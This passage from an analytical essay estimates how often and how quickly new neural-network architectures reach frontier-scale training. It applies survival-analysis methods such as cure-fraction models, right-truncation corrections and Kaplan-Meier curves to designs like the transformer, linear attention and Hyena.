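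Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, so partial copies should be useful too. The commenter conceded that one part might still provide most of the value. Byrnes answered that a partial version marks the start of his timeline only if it does something impressive that existing methods can't. He also doubted that brain-like parts would help language models, because he thinks the cortex's algorithm is the important part and language-model researchers already use most of the rest.

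Byrnes returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Relying heavily on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, he estimated that, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. The estimate excludes better data and longer contexts, which he considers important. He concluded that researchers quickly get close to the best that a design can do with the data and hardware they have. If so, a new paradigm would not have to wait for a long series of improvements, though he wrote that the analogy with LLMs wasn't very strong evidence either way.

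The designs of the past decade give some support to Greenblatt's point about combination. Hyena, linear attention and Engram have all been used in large models alongside ordinary attention, and DeepSeek added its indexer to a finished transformer. But these are all parts of networks trained by gradient descent to predict the next token, so they provide little evidence about a learner built on other principles.

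### Three questions that need different answers

A forecaster might use the transformer's lag to answer any of these questions:

- How likely is a promising design ever to reach scale?
- If it does reach scale, how long does that take?
- How long would it take a design that people already knew to be good?

Alexander's claim about compute concerns a design already known to be good. Nobody knows yet whether the design in a new paper is good, so a reader who wonders whether it will be in every large model by 2030 needs both the chance of success and the usual delay before adoption.

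The transformer's lag would be weak evidence about the usual delay even if it had been picked at random, because it is a single case. If lags follow an exponential distribution, one observed lag of three years is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any average from 0.8 to 118 years. This distribution assumes that an architecture that will eventually succeed has the same chance of adoption in every year it is still waiting. The transformer is also far from a random draw, since people study its lag because it succeeded.

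### Designs that never scale

Medical statisticians have a standard way to describe events that may never happen, such as a relapse in a patient who might be cured. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces it to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. For architectures, the formula is

chance of reaching scale within t years = p × F(t)

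where p is the share of promising designs that ever reach scale, and F(t) is the share of those successes that take no more than t years. If a forecaster studies only designs that made it, every case in the sample is a success, which amounts to setting p to 1.

The table shows the effect with made-up values. It uses a p of 0.3 and an exponential lag with a mean of four years, so F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/4).

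| Years since the first paper | Chance of having scaled, all promising designs (%) | Chance of having scaled, successes only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 53 |
| 5 | 21 | 71 |
| 10 | 28 | 92 |

A forecaster who looks only at successes would expect most new designs to scale within five years, when about one in five actually does.

A question about a fixed date avoids this mistake, because forecasters have to allow for the possibility that a rival design fails. In May 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. By October 2025, 19 forecasters put the chance at 98 per cent. They evidently thought it very unlikely that any rival design, known or unknown, would succeed within 15 months.

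Counting every design that hasn't scaled as a failure would be the opposite mistake, because some may scale later. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, explain that researchers can't distinguish cured patients from those who will relapse after a study ends, so a study that ends too early underestimates the share who relapse. They propose considering a study long enough if only a small share of eventual relapses, such as 1 per cent, would happen after it ends.

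With exponential lags, reaching that point takes 4.6 times the average lag, or 18 years if the average is four and 28 if it is six. The neural Turing machine is 12 years old, and Hyena is less than four. The share of designs that have reached scale by now is therefore probably lower than p, even if someone counts every failure correctly.

### Recent successes look fast

Another bias affects lags even among successes. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes data on people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in the data only if they died in less than five days. The sample therefore contains too many short illnesses, and a simple average underestimates the time from symptoms to death. Statisticians call this right-truncation, because a case enters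 the sample only once its event has happened.

A list of architectures that reached scale has the same fault. Suppose that inventors published designs at an even rate over the last T years and that every design eventually scales, with exponential lags of mean m. A lag of t years can appear on the list only if the design is at least t years old, which is true of a share (T − t)/T of the designs. With T = 10, the list includes 80 per cent of the designs with a two-year lag but only 20 per cent of those with an eight-year lag. The average lag on the list is

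∫₀ᵀ t (T − t) e^(−t/m) dt / ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) e^(−t/m) dt

For T = 10 and m = 6, the top integral is 77.6 and the bottom one is 30.8, so the average is 2.5 years, while the true average is six. The average is too low because the slow successes haven't happened yet, even though the designs are dated correctly and the list is complete as of today.

| True average lag (years) | Average lag seen so far (years) | Share of eventual successes seen so far (%) |
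|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 63 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 51 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 32 |
| 24 | 3.1 | 18 |

The observed average barely changes as the true average rises from 6 to 24 years, and under these assumptions it cannot exceed 3.3 years. If only a share p of designs scale, both integrals are multiplied by p, which cancels, so a list of successes contains no information about how many designs fail.

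The bias gets worse when the number of new cases is growing, because more of the cases are then recent. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points this out for epidemics. If the number of new designs doubled every three and a half years, the average in the example would fall from 2.5 years to 2.1. Machine learning has grown quickly, so this assumption is probably more accurate than an even rate.

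In real data the effect can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the average time from infection to symptoms for 65 early COVID-19 cases from Wuhan as 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after. The estimated chance of taking more than 14 days rose from 0.06 to 0.75 per cent, a proportionally much larger change than in the average. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found a related problem in forecast records from Metaculus, caused by the way researchers put the data together, and reports that it is easy to remove.

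Truncation also makes it hard to tell whether adoption has become faster. Hyper-connections took about 19 months to reach a flagship open-weight model, and Engram took eight. But any design first published in 2024 or later that had succeeded by December 2026 necessarily took less than three years, so recent successes would show short lags even if adoption had not become faster.

Statistical methods can partly correct for truncation if the dates are known. Seaman and colleagues show that such data can't be used to determine what share of cases take longer than the whole observation period, and that any estimate from a fitted curve comes from the curve's assumed shape. They also warn that there may be a second group with much longer delays, such as very ill patients whom ventilators keep alive. Convolutional networks and LSTMs each had delays of more than a decade, which suggests that architectures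 have such a group too.

These biases don't affect both steps of Alexander's argument equally. He estimates when the next paradigm will arrive from the time since the last success, and those nine years already include the failed designs. Truncation may even make the estimate too long, because the first paper on the next paradigm could already be out but unrecognised. Only the step from invention to large-scale use rests on a successful case.

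### When "good" means "scaled"

A forecaster can avoid both problems by limiting the estimate to good designs, but only if there is a way to recognise a good design before it scales. If a design counts as good because laboratories adopted it, the claim that good designs scale quickly is partly circular. No slow or failed design can count against the claim, because it would be classed as not good enough.

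A fair test would fix the standard for a good design in advance, for example a lower loss than a well-tuned transformer over a hundredfold range of compute. RETRO would have passed some such standard in 2021, but it never reached a leading model. A standard based on the slopes that Tay and colleagues measured would have excluded mixtures of experts. When the standard is fixed in advance, the class of good designs therefore includes some failures and misses some successes, and its p is below 1.

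### What years of waiting show

The formula p × F(t) also shows how to revise a forecast for a design that is still waiting. Take 100 promising designs, of which 30 will scale, with the same average lag of four years. After five years, about 21 of the 30 have done so. The other 9 are among 79 designs that haven't scaled, so the chance that any one of these will ever scale has dropped from 30 to about 11 per cent. In general, after s years it is

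p(1 − F(s)) / [p(1 − F(s)) + 1 − p]

In the example, 1 − F(5) = e^(−5/4) = 0.287, so the result is 0.086 / 0.786 = 0.109. The chance that such a design scales within the next five years is lower, at 8 per cent.

This update is sensitive to very long lags. Suppose that half of the eventual successes have an average lag of four years and the other half an average of 20:

| Years without adoption | Chance of ever scaling, average lag of 4 years (%) | Chance of ever scaling, half of the successes with an average lag of 20 years (%) |
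|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 24 |
| 5 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 7 |

If cases like the LSTM are common, a design that has gone ten years without wide adoption is still worth some attention. These cases also raise the average lag before adoption, so they don't support forecasts that a new design will take over quickly.

The update also assumes that laboratories are looking for replacements throughout the wait. Alexander could object that they have little reason to risk a new paradigm while the old one keeps improving. They would then pass over designs for reasons unrelated to quality, and might adopt several soon after progress stalled. This objection is plausible for complete replacements but less convincing for parts of a network, since DeepSeek and MiniMax repeatedly changed their attention mechanisms while their models were still improving.

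### If people already know the design is good

The failures matter much less to Alexander's question. Capsules failed on photographs, but that is no reason to lower the chances of a design that has already passed careful tests. A forecaster who groups bad designs with those that have passed will expect too long a delay.

It is less clear when people know whether a design works. The reasoning weakness of MiniMax's hybrid attention, for example, became clear only at larger scale. A large training run may be the only convincing test for a fault like that, and by then the design has already scaled. A lag measured from the first paper therefore includes the time needed to find out whether the design works.

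Alexander and Byrnes both argue that old lags include time spent building clusters that now exist. This is a good reason to shorten an estimate whose endpoint is a fixed level of ability, such as ChatGPT's, because a laboratory can now get the necessary compute immediately. It matters less under the strict rule, which compares a run with the largest one of its own time, because by definition someone already had machines of roughly the required size. Before GPT-3, the transformer lacked a developer prepared to spend that much on it, as well as the software and experience to do so.

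Even with existing clusters, the next design would still need some of that work. MiniMax had the GPUs to train large models with linear attention but lacked mature software for running them. A design that fits the existing software would avoid most of this work. One as unusual as Byrnes's brain-like learner would probably still need nearly all of it, although he expects his to need so few chips that the delay would be short.

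Three years is probably too long an estimate for a design that is compatible with current models and has done well in a matched comparison. Engram was such a design, and it reached a flagship model within the year. But that model fell far short of the strict rule, so even this case doesn't show how long the last step to the frontier would take.

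## An estimate that counts the failures

Eleven designs from the past twelve years have histories clear enough to date, so a forecaster can compare the transformer's lag with the time elapsed for designs that failed. In the table, time runs from the month of a design's first paper to May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, or to December 2026 for designs that have not arrived. Arrival means reaching frontier training under the strict rule.

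| Design | First paper | Reached frontier training | Years to arrival, or waited so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sparse attention | April 2019 | May 2020 | 1.1 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | May 2020 | 2.9 |
| Hyena | February 2023 | Still waiting | 3.8 |
| RETRO | December 2021 | Still waiting | 5.0 |
| Performer | September 2020 | Still waiting | 6.3 |
| Linear attention | June 2020 | Still waiting | 6.5 |
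| Linformer | June 2020 | Still waiting | 6.5 |
| Reformer | January 2020 | Still waiting | 6.9 |
| Capsules | October 2017 | Still waiting | 9.2 |
| Differentiable neural computer | October 2016 | Still waiting | 10.2 |
| Neural Turing machine | October 2014 | Still waiting | 12.2 |

The two designs that reached frontier training took 2.0 years on average, but the other nine have so far gone 7.4 years on average without reaching it. Both successes also came in the same model, GPT-3, so they are hardly independent evidence.

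### The Kaplan-Meier calculation

A design that has not yet reached frontier training gives only a lower bound on its lag. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for handling them, which counts each case only for the time it was observed.

At each arrival, the method counts the designs that had waited at least that long without arriving. If there are n of them and one arrives, the share still waiting shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n. Multiplying the factors gives the curve:

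share still waiting after t years = product of (1 − 1/n) over all arrivals up to t

| Arrival | Years | Designs under observation (n) | Share still waiting | Share arrived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sparse attention | 1.1 | 11 | 10/11 = 0.909 | 9 |
| Transformer | 2.9 | 10 | 0.909 × 9/10 = 0.818 | 18 |
| Linear attention, open-weight rule only | 4.6 | 8 | 0.818 × 7/8 = 0.716 | 28 |

Under the strict rule, the calculation stops at the second row. About 18 per cent of the designs on the list have reached scale, and the curve stays flat after 2.9 years. The median lag is the time by which half the designs have reached scale, so there is no median lag here because the curve never gets near half.

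The third row adds MiniMax-01, the open-weight model from January 2025 that relied mostly on linear attention. GPT-3's weights are not public, so this looser count accepts a design that passes either rule. Nine designs were left after the transformer, but Hyena has been observed for only 3.8 years and can't be counted at year 4.6, so n is 8. The average lag of the arrivals rises to 2.9 years.

### Is linear attention's arrival solid?

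MiniMax went back to full attention within a year, so a sceptic could refuse to count its first model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided a stronger case in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 attention layers, 69 of which use a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third among all models. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 51.1 for the next-highest-scoring open-weight model.

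Other developers have made the same choice. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a smaller model from November 2026 with three Kimi Delta layers for each layer of full attention, and notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a closely related layer. Counting K3 instead of MiniMax-01 as the first arrival makes the lag 6.1 years and the share 30 per cent, so the choice of model barely changes the total.

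K3 probably doesn't meet the strict rule. The largest known run in July was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 80 trillion training tokens to reach that. Its predecessor used 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). A fivefold increase isn't impossible, and it would make the strict share 30 per cent as well.

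### Why 18 per cent is not a base rate

A base rate needs a list chosen without looking at the outcomes. Most of these eleven designs are on the list partly because they are well-known failures, and the transformer is there because it is the best-known success. The result therefore depends on which designs are included. Adding five of the dozens of other efficient-attention variants that never scaled would lower the strict share from 2 in 11 to 2 in 16, or 13 per cent. Adding mixtures of experts and gated activations, which both scaled, would raise it to 4 in 13, or 31 per cent.

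Any list of these designs is incomplete. A design that appeared only in an uncited 2019 workshop paper has left almost no trace, and a laboratory that tries a design at moderate scale and drops it usually publishes nothing. Leaving out these failures makes the estimated share of designs that reached frontier training too high. Leaving out unpublished successes inside closed laboratories makes it too low, and nobody outside those laboratories knows how many there are.

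The cases also overlap. The Reformer, the Linformer, linear attention and the Performer all appeared within nine months in 2020, and all aimed to reduce the compute and memory that attention needs for long inputs. Inputs at the time were short, so these savings were unimportant. Because the four methods waited for the same reason, they are closer to one observation than to four.

### The designs that Tay and colleagues chose

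A list made for another purpose is better. Tay and colleagues published their comparison of how architectures scale in July 2022, and they had no reason to care which ones would be in use four years later. They tested twelve architectures, which leaves ten rivals to follow if we exclude the ordinary transformer and count lightweight and dynamic convolutions as one, since they come from the same paper.

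| Design | First paper | Strict rule | Open-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | January 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Gated activations (GLU) in a transformer | February 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Performer, as tested | September 2020 | Unknown | Yes, as linear attention |
| Universal Transformer | July 2018 | Unknown, possibly GPT-6 Astra | No known case |
| Evolved Transformer | January 2019 | Doubtful, Meena | No known case |
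| Lightweight and dynamic convolutions | January 2019 | Unknown | Doubtful, short filters in K3 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | November 2017 | Unknown | No known case |
| ALBERT | September 2019 | Unknown | No known case |
| Funnel Transformer | June 2020 | Unknown | No known case |
| MLP-Mixer | May 2021 | Unknown | No known case |

Mixtures of experts met the strict rule by February 2024. Google describes Gemini 1.5 Pro as one, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known run at the time. Epoch AI inferred the first number from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but even if the estimate were too high by that much, the model would still be above a tenth of Ultra's total. The evidence for gated activations is firmer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses them, and its training took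 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three quarters of Ultra's total.

The Performer is hard to classify. The table of eleven lists it as not yet having reached frontier training, but the version that Tay and colleagues tested lacked its random features and was a plain form of linear attention, which did reach frontier training with MiniMax-01.

The count is therefore 2 in 10 under the strict rule and 3 in 10 under the open-weight rule. With so few cases, the true share could be very different. The usual 95 per cent interval for 2 in 10 excludes shares so low that two or more successes would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and shares so high that two or fewer would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

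| Count | Share (%) | 95 per cent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, 2 in 10 | 20 | 3 to 56 |
| Open-weight rule, 3 in 10 | 30 | 7 to 65 |
| Strict rule, designs still waiting in July 2022, 0 in 8 | 0 | 0 to 37 |
| Open-weight rule, the same designs, 1 in 8 | 13 | 0.3 to 53 |

The last two rows are there because this list wasn't fully blind either. Google had already trained GLaM, a large mixture of experts, in December 2021 and PaLM, which uses gated activations, in April 2022. PaLM was the largest known run when it came out. Both strict successes probably came before Tay and colleagues published. Of the eight designs whose outcome was still unknown at that point, none is known to have reached frontier training in the four years since.

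A second, smaller bias is that Tay and colleagues picked gated activations and the mixture of softmaxes because they had done well in the earlier comparison by Narang and colleagues. Without those two, the strict count is 1 in 8, with an interval from 0.3 to 53 per cent. Gated activations are also a very small change to a transformer, so a forecaster interested in replacements for it might exclude them anyway.

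Tracking all 40-odd modifications that Narang and colleagues tested would narrow the range a good deal. If 8 of 40 had succeeded, the interval would be 9 to 36 per cent. The sample would still consist of changes to the transformer, most of them minor.

### Moving the starting date

A design's lag depends on which paper counts as the first. Bahdanau and colleagues published attention for translation in September 2014, and counting from that paper gives the transformer a lag of 5.7 years. An image model from February 2018 restricted attention to nearby positions, and counting from that model gives fixed sparse attention a lag of 2.3 years. These earlier dates double the average lag for the two arrivals to 4.0 years. The share rises from 18 to 20 per cent if the waiting designs keep their dates, and stays at 18 if their dates also move back far enough.

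For mixtures of experts, the lag depends heavily on which paper is taken as the start. GLaM came 11 months after the Switch Transformer, 4.9 years after Google's 2017 paper on sparsely gated experts, and about 30 years after the original proposal in 1991.

The time could also be measured from a design's first strong result on something bigger than a toy problem. For the transformer, Google's BERT in October 2018 is a reasonable choice, and GPT-3 followed 1.6 years later. The first Sparse Transformer paper already had such a result, so the average falls to 1.3 years. Neural Turing machines, differentiable neural computers and capsules arguably never had one, and removing them from the list raises the share to 2 in 8, or 25 per cent. This starting point suits a forecaster assessing a design that already has good results. It also leaves more room for hindsight, because people remember the early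 results of designs that later succeeded.

### Counting descendants

The estimate depends most on how we define a descendant. Under a strict definition, a forecaster could reasonably exclude GPT-3's sparse layers because they saved so little compute. Only the transformer would then count, giving an estimate of 1 in 11, or 9 per cent.

A generous count could plausibly include Hyena. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists a convolution four tokens wide in the model's linear-attention layers, and Ku and colleagues credit Hyena with putting short filters on queries, keys and values. K3 does not use the long filter that gave Hyena its reputation for reach. Counting Hyena anyway adds an arrival at 3.4 years and raises the open-weight share from 28 to 36 per cent.

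The neural Turing machine has a claim too. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a small matrix S in each head. For a token with key k and value v, it first fades the rows and reads what the matrix currently returns for that key, r = Σᵢ k(i) S(i). Then it corrects every row:

S(i) ← S(i) + β k(i) (v − r)

If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the next read with the same key returns exactly v. The new value has replaced the old one, which is what the erase and add vectors of 2014 were for. Here the key comes from the token alone and never from an earlier read in the same layer, so the model can process a text in parallel blocks. But codepointer explains the design as linear attention with corrections and forgetting added step by step, and doesn't mention neural Turing machines. I left this design out of the main count because a shared purpose doesn't show that one design descended from the other.

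If we accepted every resemblance, we would also credit the Reformer with DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer, the Linformer with V4's compression, RETRO with Engram and the Performer with lightning attention. Eight of the eleven designs (73 per cent) would then have reached frontier training within six years, with a median lag of 4.8 years.

### Coding closed models as unknown

The strict count so far assumes that an architecture with no known frontier run never had one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives reason to doubt this assumption. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes architecture. Disclosure also seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the index added new questions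 and new companies.

The Kaplan-Meier method can deal with this by ending the observation earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its architecture, so suppose that outsiders lost sight of the frontier then. Hyena was one month old and drops out before the first arrival. RETRO, the Performer, the Linformer and linear attention drop out before the transformer's 2.9 years. Only ten designs are under observation at the first arrival and five at the second:

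9/10 × 4/5 = 0.72

so the share arrived is 28 per cent instead of 18. The correction assumes that the hidden designs had the same prospects as the visible ones. If laboratories are keenest to hide what works, even 28 per cent is too low.

Two more architectures on Tay and colleagues' list could count as successes. If GPT-6 Astra is looped, as Latent.Space reported, the Universal Transformer reached frontier training after 8.2 years and the strict count is 3 in 10. Google built its Meena chatbot from Evolved Transformer blocks in January 2020 and trained it with roughly a third of GPT-3's compute, which was easily enough to qualify at the time. But Meena learned only from conversations, so it is hard to call it general-purpose. Including both makes the count 4 in 10, with an interval of 12 to 74 per cent.

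| How the eleven designs are counted | Share arrived (%) |
|---|---|
| Strict rule, without GPT-3's sparse layers | 9 |
| Strict rule | 18 |
| Strict rule, from the earliest idea | 18 to 20 |
| Strict rule, from the first strong result | 25 |
| Strict rule, observation ends in March 2023 | 28 |
| Open-weight rule | 28 |
| Open-weight rule, with Hyena's short filters | 36 |
| Open-weight rule, with every resemblance | 73 |

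### A number for each question

The best available estimate of the chance that a promising design ever reaches scale comes from Tay and colleagues' list. It is about 20 per cent under the strict rule and 30 per cent under the open-weight rule. The intervals are so wide that anything from 5 to 50 per cent would be defensible for the strict rule, so the evidence suggests that success isn't the normal outcome but supports little beyond that. The estimate for a proposal to replace attention altogether should be near the bottom of that range, since the clearest strict successes on the list kept attention.

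The observed averages of 2.0 and 2.9 years underestimate how long successful designs take to reach frontier training, because they leave out slow designs that haven't reached it yet. The truncation formula gives a rough correction. If designs appear evenly over twelve years and lags are exponential, an observed average of 2.0 years corresponds to a true average of 2.8, and 2.9 corresponds to about 6. Adding one more successful design doubles the estimate, so this record can't support a range narrower than three to six years. Combined with a 20 per cent chance of success, that range gives a new design an 11 to 16 per cent chance of reaching frontier training within five years.

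For a design already known to be good, a reasonable estimate is one to two years from the convincing test rather than from the first paper. The transformer took 1.6 years from BERT to GPT-3. Hyper-connections and Engram reached flagship open-weight models 1.6 and 0.7 years after their first papers. However, recent successes are bound to look quick, and neither model was near the strict threshold. The estimate assumes that the design runs on existing software. A design that doesn't, as was the case with MiniMax's linear attention, should get a longer estimate.
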